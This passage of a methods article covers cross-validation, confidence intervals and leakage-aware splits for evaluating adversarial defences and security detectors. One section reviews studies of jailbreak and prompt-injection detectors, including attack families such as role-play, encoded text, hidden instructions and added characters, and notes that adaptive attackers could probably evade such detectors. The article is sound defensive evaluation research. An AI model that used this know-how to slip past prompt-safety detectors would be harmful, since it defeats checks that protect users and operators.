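2. Train a model on all K − 1 folds and measure its accuracy on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two accuracies.
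4. Subtract the part of this squared difference that comes from the limited size of the fold set aside, which is the variance of its scores divided by the number of examples in it.
5. Do the same for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, then average the results.

The method rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{estimate}-\text{true})^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{estimate}-\text{held-out})^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{held-out}-\text{true})^2\big]$$

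Here "true" means the accuracy of the model from step 2 on unlimited new data. The held-out fold serves as the fresh dataset that an ordinary run lacks, so the squared difference includes the error that the inner folds share. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the procedure fits more models than a single run does.

Suppose 1,000 images are split into five folds and the squared difference averages 20 square points. The sampling variance of a 200-image fold at 50% accuracy accounts for 12.5 of these, leaving 7.5. Bates and colleagues multiply this remainder by (K − 1)/K, here 4/5, because the inner cross-validation uses less data than the full one. The result is 6 square points, or a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.6 if the images were treated as independent.

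The table shows how often 90% confidence intervals, which should miss 10% of the time, missed the error of a model fitted to all the data. The second row is for a slightly different version of the problem with 90 observations. The last column is for a single split, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

| Simulated problem | Ordinary cross-validation | Nested | Single split |
|---|---|---|---|
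| Classification, 100 observations, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 13% |
| Classification, 90 observations, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 16% |
| Regression, 50 observations, 500 features | 22% | 12% | 22% |
| Regression, 100 observations, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 15% |

Nested intervals were 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the ordinary ones in these problems. Single-split intervals were more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones and still missed the true value too often.

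These datasets are far smaller than CIFAR-10, and the coverage problem shrinks as the data grow. For ordinary linear regression with 20 features, the usual intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 observations. The warning therefore applies most directly to small datasets, such as medical images from a few dozen patients.

The procedure is hard to use for robustness evaluation because it requires fitting so many models. Bates and colleagues used ten folds and 200 random divisions, which means fitting 20,000 models if the procedure is run as written. A single division into five folds requires 25. Fitting 25 models is practical for a small classifier of phishing websites, but hardly for an adversarially trained image network, which the evaluator must also attack afresh after each fit.

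### Intervals for the K trained models

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) reaches a more optimistic result by estimating something easier, the average test error of the K models that the evaluator actually trained. Its interval has the usual form, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of a standard deviation divided by √n, and its coverage approaches the stated level as n grows. An unlucky dataset that makes all K models worse isn't a source of error, because the target is the test error of those same models.

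The result requires the training method to be stable. One sufficient condition uses the difference between the loss on a test example and the model's average loss. When a single training example is replaced, the mean squared change in this difference has to shrink faster than 1/n. A change that raises the loss equally on every test example leaves the difference the same. The paper cites results that make this condition plausible for several common methods, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. For methods that use random numbers, the guarantee applies to the seeds used.

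Robust accuracy fits this framework, because whether an image is still classified correctly under attack depends only on that image, the model and the attack's random choices. The framework would not cover a defence whose predictions depend on the other images in the batch. It is less clear whether adversarial training is stable enough, and a method that collapses on some training sets almost certainly isn't. Bates and colleagues warn that stability may fail with small samples or many features, conditions like those in their own simulation.

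The two papers are therefore compatible. Bayle's interval is suitable for estimating how robust these K networks are, but it is too narrow for estimating how robust the method's networks would be on average over new datasets. For the second estimate, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, propose resampling the data and using a statistical model to separate the variation between datasets from the variation between splits. This is faster than a full bootstrap but still requires retraining many times.

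### Comparing two defences on the same folds

Suppose the evaluator tests defence A, from the opening example, and defence B on the same folds, with the same perturbation budget and equally strong attacks.

| Fold | Defence A | Defence B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 45 | 3 |
| 2 | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| 3 | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Mean | 50 | 48 | 2 |

The ordinary paired t-test uses only the last column:

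1. The differences deviate from their mean by 1, −1, 2, −2 and 0. The squares add up to 10.
2. Dividing by K − 1 = 4 gives a variance, s², of 2.5.
3. The standard error of the mean difference is √(2.5/5), or 0.71 points.
4. The t statistic is 2/0.71 = 2.83.

With four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of folds), the 5% threshold is 2.78, so A's lead is barely significant. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points.

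This calculation assumes that the five differences are independent. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, provide a correction that replaces 1/K in the standard error with a larger number:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac1K+\frac1{K-1}\right)s^2}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{(0.20+0.25)\times2.5}}=\frac{2}{1.06}=1.89$$

The interval widens to between −0.9 and 4.9 points, so the lead is no longer significant. The added term is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set, which is 1/(K − 1) in K-fold cross-validation. Adding it is equivalent to assuming that any two differences have a correlation of 1/K, or 0.2 with five folds.

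Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for repeated random splits, where each repetition draws new training and test sets and the test sets may overlap. The correction is only a rule of thumb for K-fold cross-validation, and the true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.2. The exact value hardly matters in this example, because a correlation of only 0.008 would bring t below the threshold. The ordinary test found a significant difference only because it assumes the fold results are independent.

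Pairing is still well worth doing. A and B both did worst on fold 3 and best on fold 4. If the evaluator compared the two sets of scores as separate samples, the standard error would be √((14.5 + 29)/5), or 2.95 points, and t would be 0.68. Pairing removes the variation that both defences share, which is nearly all of the variation here. Testing the defences on different folds, or at different perturbation budgets, would lose this advantage.

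Bayle and colleagues go further and pair the individual images. Suppose each fold has 200 images, so A leads by 20 images out of 1,000. If 35 images survive only with A and 15 survive only with B, the standard error of the lead is 0.70 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. If the stability conditions hold and the sample is large enough, this is fairly good evidence that A's five networks are more robust on average than B's five. The corrected t-test gives weaker evidence that A's training method would produce more robust networks on new datasets.

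None of these tests can detect a difference in attack error between the two models. If the attack on A misses 2 percentage points more adversarial examples than the attack on B in every fold, A's whole lead is an artefact. Because this gap is constant, it doesn't increase the spread of the differences, so the tests can't distinguish it from a real advantage.

### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich compared several statistical tests by simulating pairs of learning algorithms with equal error rates and counting how often each test found a difference. An ordinary t-test on repeated random splits gave so many false positives that he advises never using this method. The same test on ten-fold cross-validation gave fewer false positives, but still somewhat too many.

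His alternative repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. In each repetition, the evaluator divides the data in half, trains both defences on each half and tests them on the other. This gives two differences per repetition, and s²ᵢ, the variance within repetition i, is half the square of the gap between them. The statistic is

$$\tilde t=\frac{d_{1}}{\sqrt{\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i^2}}$$

where d₁ is the first difference from the first repetition. The 5% threshold, with five degrees of freedom, is 2.57. Using one difference in the numerator looks wasteful, but Dietterich found that links between folds sometimes made the mean difference very inaccurate, which produced false positives.

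Suppose the five pairs of differences are (3, 1), (4, 0), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 2). Their variances are 2, 8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 2.3, so the statistic is 3/√2.3 = 1.98. If the first pair had been (1, 3) instead, the statistic would have been 1/√2.3 = 0.66. Neither value is significant, but it is unsatisfying that the statistic depends this much on the arbitrary order of the two halves.

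Two-fold cross-validation helps by keeping the training sets separate, though each is still the other's test set. Dietterich admits that several of the test's independence assumptions are false and justifies the test by its performance in experiments. But two-fold cross-validation also increases training-size bias, because each model trains on only half the data. If robust accuracy rises by 3 points with each doubling of the training data, both defences will score about 3 points too low, compared with about 1 point in five-fold cross-validation.

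For algorithms that the evaluator can run only once, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test. It uses one split and counts the test images that only the first model gets right (a) and those that only the second gets right (b). The difference is significant at the 5% level when (|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b) exceeds 3.84. In the earlier example of a new layer that fixed 300 errors and introduced 260, the result is 2.7, which isn't significant. The test takes little compute and suits comparing two trained networks, but it doesn't measure how the result would change with different training images or seeds.

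### Repeating the cross-validation

An evaluator can also reshuffle the data and rerun all K folds, perhaps ten times. This averages out the effect of which images land in which fold and, if each run uses new seeds, some of the randomness in training. But every repetition uses the same n images. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that repeated splits don't provide independent results, so the obstacle identified by the theorem remains.

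Repetitions reuse the same images, so counting the repeated scores as new evidence overstates the certainty of the result. Suppose ten repetitions of the comparison between A and B give 50 differences, again with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.5. The ordinary standard error falls to √(2.5/50), or 0.22 points, and t rises to 8.9. With a hundred repetitions, t would be 28.

The corrected standard error is √((1/50 + 1/4) × 2.5), or 0.82 points, which gives a t of 2.43. Adding more repetitions can't reduce the standard error below √(2.5/4), or 0.79. The t exceeds 2.01, the threshold for 49 degrees of freedom, but that threshold is based on the 50 differences giving 49 independent pieces of information about the variance. Since they all come from one dataset, a result this close to the threshold is weak evidence.

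### Many defences and many attacks

At a 5% significance threshold, one test in 20 gives a false positive on average when there are no real differences. A researcher who compares two equally robust defences under four attacks at five perturbation budgets runs 20 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. Results for the same networks are strongly correlated, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

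For attacks, scoring by the per-example worst case removes most of the problem, because it leaves one comparison at each budget instead of four. The researcher can also choose one main budget in advance and present the others as a curve.

Comparing ten defences with each other takes 45 tests. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest safeguard against false positives, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With five folds, this raises the threshold for t from 2.78 to about 8.4, which few real differences would reach. If the researcher only compares one new defence with the other nine, the threshold is about 5.4. Five folds can't reliably rank ten defences that differ by a point or two, and putting the highest mean in bold hides that uncertainty.

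### The lowest fold

The lowest of several noisy scores is low partly by chance, so A's lowest fold, 45%, is an unreliable worst case to report. If all five models had a true robust accuracy of 50% and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the lowest score would average about 45.6%. With ten folds and the same spread, it would average about 44.1%, so the lowest score also depends on K.

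A sixth score from the same process would have a one in six chance of being the lowest. Even if we optimistically assume the scores are independent, a 95% prediction interval for one new score runs from 38% to 62%.

The "worst case" in the definition of robust accuracy covers every permitted change to each image, whereas the lowest fold is only the worst of five random parts of the data, under the attacks that the evaluator ran. A stronger attack could reduce accuracy to below 45% on all five folds. To guarantee a minimum robust accuracy on the tested images, the evaluator needs certified robustness, which still does not guarantee the result for images outside the test set.

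## When random folds overstate robustness

Random folds rest on an assumption that no interval or corrected test can repair, which is that each test input is an independent draw from the distribution that supplied the training data. It fails in several common situations:

- The dataset contains near-duplicates, such as two copies of a phishing page with different logos.
- Several records come from one patient or device, so a model can recognise the scanner instead of the disease.
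- Several prompts, or several altered copies of an image, come from one original.
- The data have an order in time, and shuffling puts later inputs into training and earlier ones into the test.
- Every kind of attack in the test also appears in training.

Shuffling usually splits related records across folds. Suppose a dataset consists of groups of ten related records, and the evaluator uses five random folds. A test record has no related record in the training set only if the other nine all fall in its own fold, which happens about once in two million times. Even if the groups are only pairs, four out of five test records have their partner in the training set.

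Leaks like these can inflate robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy, because adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) compares F1 scores from different ways of splitting the data for detectors of malicious network traffic, where a single attack campaign can produce many similar connections. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On CIC-IDS2017, a popular collection of recorded traffic, the best F1 was 0.997 with a random split, but 0.596 when Campos held out one whole campaign at a time.

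Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. On a version of the collection with corrected labels, the best F1 with whole campaigns held out was 0.949, so errors in the original data probably caused much of the drop. Some held-out campaigns also used attack tools that were absent from the training data, which made the test harder.

A leak can also raise one measure and leave another almost unchanged. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a detector caught 79.65% of attacks when each recording session stayed on one side of the split, and 93.65% under random splitting. Its average F1 hardly changed (88.07% and 88.00%), because random splitting also produced more false alarms.

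### Matching the split to the claim

The remedy is to hold out whatever will be new when the model is in use.

| Split | What stays out of training | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | A random part of the records | The method works on more data from the same sources and period |
| Grouped folds | Every record from certain patients, devices, requests or campaigns | It works on new patients, devices, requests or campaigns of the same sort |
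| Time-ordered split | Everything after a cut-off date | A model trained now will work on later data |
| Leave-one-source-out | One whole dataset, hospital or network | The method works on data collected elsewhere |
| Leave-one-attack-out | Every example of one kind of attack | It works against kinds of attack that it wasn't trained on |

For grouped folds, the evaluator assigns whole groups to folds instead of single records, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 72 patients. The two leave-one-out designs are grouped folds with a single source or kind of attack in each fold. The evaluator must exclude the held-out group from tuning as well as training. *EVAX* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks on computer processors, removes all samples of the held-out attack from both.

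Holding out only part of a group limits what a test can show. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) holds out all the normal traffic from one type of farm sensor but divides the attack traffic at random. This test can show whether a new sensor would set off false alarms, but not whether the detector would catch a new attack.

### Leaving out whole datasets: "When Benchmarks Lie"

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied leave-one-source-out to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and openly harmful requests. The data are 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin ran each prompt through the language model Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes, at the end of the user's message. Fomin then trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate malicious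 prompts from benign ones. Two datasets shared the same instructions, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 to hold out in turn.

The study's main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

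The classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on a held-out test set, but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. It therefore misranked about 9% of positive-negative pairs on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation. The held-out test set did not reveal this drop because its prompts came from six of the datasets used in training. Accuracy on each of those six was between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points lower when that whole dataset was left out.

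Fomin also found gaps with three other language models: 8.0 points of AUC for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B, compared with 8.4 for Llama. (The AUCs printed for Qwen-3.5-2B, 0.998 and 0.829, differ by 16.9 points.) For these three models, Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets. This makes the results on those datasets look better than they should, so the true gaps may be slightly larger.

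Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. It could learn, for example, that anything formatted like an office email is harmless. Given the datasets' sizes and malicious shares, a classifier that identified the dataset perfectly and used no other information would label about 90% of prompts correctly under random folds, with an AUC of about 0.97, but would be useless on a new dataset.

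The activations contain this information. A second classifier identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time from the same activations, and 96.6% of the time from a sparser encoding of an earlier layer. This doesn't prove that the shortcut causes the gap, and Fomin doesn't say it does. Removing 14 sparse features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The signs of a prompt's source and of malice therefore seem to overlap, which may be why none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

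Research on Android malware detection provides more direct evidence of this kind of shortcut. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained five detectors on benign apps from one group of app markets and malware from another. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.94 when tested on the same arrangement. The scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.08 when the researchers swapped the two groups of markets, because the detectors had mostly learned to tell the markets apart.

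Part of Fomin's gap may come from how the study combines results. A different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and the best threshold for separating malicious from benign prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. The combined AUC compares scores across these classifiers, so it can fall even when each one ranks the prompts within its own dataset well. A company that had to fix one threshold in advance would have the same problem, though recalibration might solve some of it. Some of the failures are in the ranking itself, since the AUC was only 0.655 within BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

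Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in other datasets, so leaving out a benign dataset could still leave some of its prompts in training. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap between random-fold and leave-one-dataset-out scores.

Fomin works at Zenity, a security company that could gain from doubts about existing detectors. But the main result also counts against the paper's own classifiers, and others can check it because the code is public.

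The study doesn't test adaptive attackers, since nobody rewrote its prompts to get past the classifiers. The 0.912 is therefore a score on unfamiliar prompts, and someone who searched for prompts that evade the detector could probably lower the score much further.

### Many prompts from one request

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve collections of attacks and found a less visible kind of duplication in one of them, SAA. The prompts in SAA all make the same harmful request and differ mainly in a string of characters added to the end.

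If an evaluator divided 500 prompts that all make the same request into five random folds, each detector would train on 400 of them and be tested on the other 100. It could catch all 100 by memorising the request, without learning anything that would help with a different one. The prompts therefore belong in one fold. A confidence interval that counted them as 500 independent results would also be far too narrow, because they cover only one request.

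Tehabsim and colleagues built a replacement, SAA-850, which puts 850 different requests into the same kind of attack. They used it to test MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of known benign and malicious prompts. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, MTK caught 11.4% of the original SAA prompts and 11.2% of SAA-850 on Llama-2. On Mistral, it caught 100% and 99.9%. The repeated request in the original prompts had not distorted these results, probably because MTK's reference examples included no SAA prompts to match it against.

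How to group the prompts in SAA-850 depends on the claim. To test a detector on new requests, the evaluator can make each request a group that contains its versions with and without the added characters. To test it on new attacks, all 850 prompts belong in one group because they share a method.

Random folds can also understate the false-alarm rate on benign prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to allow a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A random split of Dolly would not have revealed this increase.

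Tehabsim and colleagues' results also show why a high AUC can mislead. MTK caught only 11.4% of the SAA prompts on Llama-2, although its AUC was 0.942. Most of the attack scores lay just below the threshold. Lowering it slightly would have caught them all, while raising false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6%. Like Fomin, they tested only published prompts, with no attacker adapting to the detector.

### Data ordered in time

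Malware researchers had found years earlier that random folds can overstate performance when the data changes over time. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. Under ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid had 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

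Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Random folds nearly always put some members of each family into training, but a detector in use has to classify programs from families that appeared after its training ended. Part of the drop may also be due to less training data, since the time-ordered detectors trained on one year of data, while the cross-validated ones trained on nine tenths of three years.

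Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. The malware and the benign apps in each test period have the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to separate old apps from new ones.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third condition matters because F1 depends heavily on the share of malware in the data. A detector that flags every app has an F1 of 0.18 if 10% of the apps are malware and 0.95 if 90% are. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data that were 86% malware.

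Since detectors get worse with age, Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a measure called area under time (AUT). If f₁ to f_N are the scores in N successive test periods, then

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}$$

Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, give an AUT of 0.6.

The choice of test changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score. In ten-fold cross-validation with 10% malware, DREBIN scored about the same as a third detector, which was based on deep learning. Over two years of time-ordered testing, the deep-learning detector scored highest, with an AUT of 0.64, although DREBIN did better in the first few months.

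A single time-ordered split can mislead too. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. On one dataset, the detector DREBIN had AUTs of 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80, while MalScan had 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. An evaluator who tried only the last pair would have preferred MalScan, which did worse on the other three. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several such splits, which serve roughly the same purpose as folds in undated data.

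The decline need not be steady either. *McNdroid* (2026) reports that detectors trained on apps from 2013 did much worse on apps from 2016 and later than on apps from 2014, but their performance did not always fall as the apps got newer. All of these tests need dated examples from a long enough period. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, a single snapshot cannot show change over time, however it is split.

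### Attacks of a kind seen in training

A defence can also learn to handle the particular attacks in its training data. In image classification, for example, networks trained against FGSM can withstand it and still fail against attacks with several steps. Random folds hide this weakness because they put every kind of attack in both the training and test data.

The following numbers are invented. Two detectors, X and Y, each raise false alarms on 1% of benign prompts. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector catches in each of four families, first under random folds and then with that whole family left out of training.

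| Attack family | X, random folds | X, family left out | Y, random folds | Y, family left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 98 | 70 | 91 | 84 |
| Encoded text | 97 | 35 | 89 | 76 |
| Hidden instructions | 99 | 60 | 92 | 85 |
| Added characters | 98 | 35 | 88 | 75 |
| Mean | 98 | 50 | 90 | 80 |

X beats Y by 8 points under random folds and loses by 30 under leave-one-attack-out. Both results are correct; they differ because random folds test on attack families seen in training, while leave-one-attack-out tests on a family that was held out. If a share q of future attacks comes from new families, X will catch about 98 − 48q per cent of all attacks and Y about 90 − 10q. The two rates are equal when q is 8/38, so Y is better once more than about 21% of attacks are from new families.

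King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, found a real reversal. They recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent, some of them under attack, and tested ten detectors on two kinds of evidence. One was the text that the agent handled, including its messages and tool descriptions. The other was the system calls, the requests that the agent's tools made to the operating system. These are the AUCs for one detector, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B:

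| Evidence | Five random folds | Seven attack families, each left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.925 | 0.688 |
| System calls only | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.791 |

With random folds, the detector did slightly better using both text and system calls, but against new attack families it did much better with system calls alone. What it had learned from the text seems not to have carried over. However, when King and colleagues left out whole families, seven of the ten detectors still did best with both kinds of evidence.

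A detector may need only a few examples of a new attack to catch it. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA, none of which appeared in the test. On Llama-3, the share of SAA prompts that MTK caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average over the other eleven attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Random folds would have put SAA prompts into training, so the evaluator would not have seen the 0.2% detection rate.

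Comparing a random split with a separate test set doesn't isolate the effect of new attacks as cleanly. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy was 19 to 23 points lower on an official test set that included new types of attack than on a random split. It attributes the whole gap to the new types because the models and data processing were the same, but the two test sets may also have differed in other ways.

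Leave-one-attack-out results also depend on how the evaluator groups attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar collections of harmful requests. When Fomin left out one at a time, keeping the other in the training data, accuracy on the two was 71.1%. When Fomin left out both at once, it fell to 44.6%. Anyone who claims that a detector works on new kinds of attack should therefore say which attacks were left out together.

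## The case for reporting robustness across folds, and the objections

A researcher who proposes a new defence usually reports the robust accuracy of one network on one test set. The argument for reporting several folds has four premises:

1. A claim that a training method produces robust models should hold for more than one draw of data.
2. One train-test split can't show that it does.
3. Folds can show it in part.
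4. The cost is acceptable.

### Claims about a model and claims about a method

The first premise holds for researchers. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) points out that researchers who show a new algorithm beating an old one on a real dataset implicitly claim that it will also win on other datasets. The premise seems irrelevant to a company that deploys one classifier, because the company needs an attack on that classifier, not an average over folds.

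A company that retrains its model depends on the training method. If it refits a malware detector every month, last month's robustness result is a poor guide to next month's detector unless the method produces similarly robust models each time.

Le and Cao object to judging a single chosen network, even when it is the one in use. They argue that picking the best seed amounts to tuning on the test data, and that a large gain from a new seed gives little reason to think the network has learned the structure of its task. Using a separate test set avoids the first problem. Whether the network has learned that structure matters less for certified robustness, because a proof that no adversarial example exists near an image is valid regardless of how the network became robust. Le and Cao also cite an earlier study of ordinary accuracy in which networks' scores on two test sets had a correlation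 of only 3.1%.

### Fixed test sets and comparability

Nearly everyone who works on CIFAR-10 tests on the same 10,000 images, so results from different papers can be compared. Bunzel could compare 98 robust models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models of the same architecture or year because their designers had all used the same test set. If each paper had drawn its own folds, a one-point gap between two models could have come from differences between the folds. Publishing the trained network also lets other researchers attack it, as the designers of AutoAttack did with dozens of defences.

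*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a shared collection of datasets, gives another reason for a fixed split. If someone reimplements a deterministic method and gets a slightly lower accuracy on the official split, the new code must differ from the old. With five random folds, the shortfall might be ordinary variation. This reason is weaker for adversarial training, which is random. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that different graphics processors and software versions also changed their results. The argument for a fixed split still applies to attacks on a published network, because the network doesn't have to be retrained.

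A fixed split would be enough for comparing methods if it always ranked them correctly. *Learning Distributed Representations from Reviews for Collaborative Filtering* (2018) tested recommendation models on five random folds. Scores varied a lot between folds, but the models' relative performance was consistent, and the paper concludes that one split is enough if everyone uses it. However, *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports that in language processing, Gorman and Bedrick got different rankings from standard splits than from random ones. Rankings usually stay the same across splits when the gaps between methods are large compared with the noise. New defences often lead by only a point or two, so their ranking may change with the split.

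*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) describes a case where relying on one split probably helped a winner. The organisers scored entries on ten cross-validation splits in 2015 but on only one in 2017, which saved them a lot of work. They later reran the 2017 winner with 1,500 random seeds on a task where it had done particularly well. Very few runs matched its competition score, so its seed was probably lucky. In simulations based on five deep-learning tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that comparing two methods by one run each missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and reported a false one about 10% of the time.

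The case for a fixed test set is a good reason to keep it, but researchers can add folds as well. They can make the folds from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and keep the official test images for a final network trained on all 50,000. Khan and colleagues shuffled their data with a fixed seed, so others can recreate the same folds. Publishing the K networks would let others attack those too. *The UCR Time Series Archive* likewise presents the single split as a minimum check and allows additional cross-validation.

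*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* finds that random splits consistently overestimate performance on new data. It instead recommends collecting more varied data or, if that isn't possible, splitting the existing data in deliberately difficult ways. Random folds have the same bias, which grouped folds can reduce.

### What folds can establish

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness changes the results, using 200 training runs per source on each task. Resampling the data caused the most variation. The network's initial parameters generally caused less than half as much variance, so a researcher who varies only the initialization seed misses most of the variation.

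But another of their results weakens the second premise. On the three classification tasks, the spread from resampling the data was close to what the binomial formula gives for the test set alone. The limited number of test images seems to explain most of that spread, so a researcher with one split could calculate nearly the same margin of error without retraining. These results are for ordinary accuracy, though, and robust accuracy may depend more on the training images. It seemed to for one of Khan's CIFAR-10 models, whose scores varied about three times as much as the formula predicts. Without retraining, a researcher can't tell which case applies to a new defence.

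Luo and Barber prove a limit on what any amount of retraining can show. Suppose a researcher wants to confirm that a method's average error is below a threshold τ, wrongly confirming it at most a share α of the time. The researcher can run the method as often as they like but assumes nothing about the method or the data. The chance of confirming a true claim is then at most about

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tau-R}{1-\tau}\right)^{N/n}$$

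where R is the true average error, N is the number of examples available and n is the size of each training set. (This version leaves out a tiny correction and assumes that the worst possible error is 100%.)

Suppose a method's robust accuracy averages 50% and a researcher wants to confirm that it exceeds 30%. In terms of error, R is 0.5 and τ is 0.7. With five folds of CIFAR-10, N/n is 60,000/48,000, or 1.25, so at α = 5% the chance of confirming the claim is at most 9.5%. If the method had the same error with only 12,000 training images, the limit would rise to 64%, but a network trained on so few images would probably be much less robust. The theorem concerns error on unaltered inputs, but the same limit should apply to robust error because it is also a score between 0 and 1 for each example.

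The limit exists because a method might perform much worse whenever its training data contain some rare kind of image. If the dataset has no such image, no way of dividing it will reveal the problem. Luo and Barber show that assuming stability removes the limit only if the method is so stable that all its models have nearly the same error, in which case testing one model is enough.

Folds can still provide evidence against a method, although the theorem, which is about guarantees, makes them seem unnecessary for very stable methods and insufficient for the rest. If five networks keep 50%, 51%, 12%, 49% and 50% accuracy under attack, the method sometimes collapses, and a researcher who trained only one network would probably have missed the collapse. Five similar scores are weaker evidence, but they make frequent collapse unlikely. A method that collapsed on half of its training sets would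 avoid collapse in all five independent trials only about 3% of the time, and somewhat more often with overlapping folds.

### The cost

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) measures computation in gradient passes, each consisting of one forward computation and one backpropagation. Ordinary training takes one pass per update. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes 11, because building the adversarial examples takes ten more. Five folds of adversarial training therefore take about 55 times as much computation as one ordinary training run with the same number of updates. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts ten-step training at 9 times the computation of ordinary training, which would make five folds 45 times. This figure is probably lower because the attack steps don't need gradients for the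 parameters.

Most of this multiple comes from adversarial training itself. The folds add five runs to the one the researcher would have done anyway. Because each of the five uses a smaller training set, together they take as much compute as four full runs if the number of passes through the data stays the same.

How long those runs take depends on the model. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Mądry's seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics processor. At that rate, five folds would have taken about 20 days. The paper reduces the overhead by using one backpropagation to update both the parameters and the adversarial examples. But this changes the training method, so it can't replace a different defence that is being tested.

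The most robust networks take far more computation to train. Bartoldson's best CIFAR-10 network, with 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. At the processor speed implied by the paper's other estimates, that is about 27 days on one processor, or 137 days for five folds. A strict rotation would also require retraining the image generator for every fold, because a generator trained on all the training images has been trained on the held-out ones too.

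For small models, the extra computation is hardly an objection. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) averages results under four attacks over folds of about 62,600 loans each. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) trains one network for each of ten folds, attacks them with FGSM and PGD, and reports each fold's score and the standard deviation. It also combines the ten networks into an ensemble, which must be tested on data from outside the folds.

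Researchers who can't afford folds have cheaper options, but these capture fewer sources of variation:

| Method | Training runs | Test images | Training images | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the test set | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| A fresh test set | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Several seeds on one split | One per seed | No | No | Yes |
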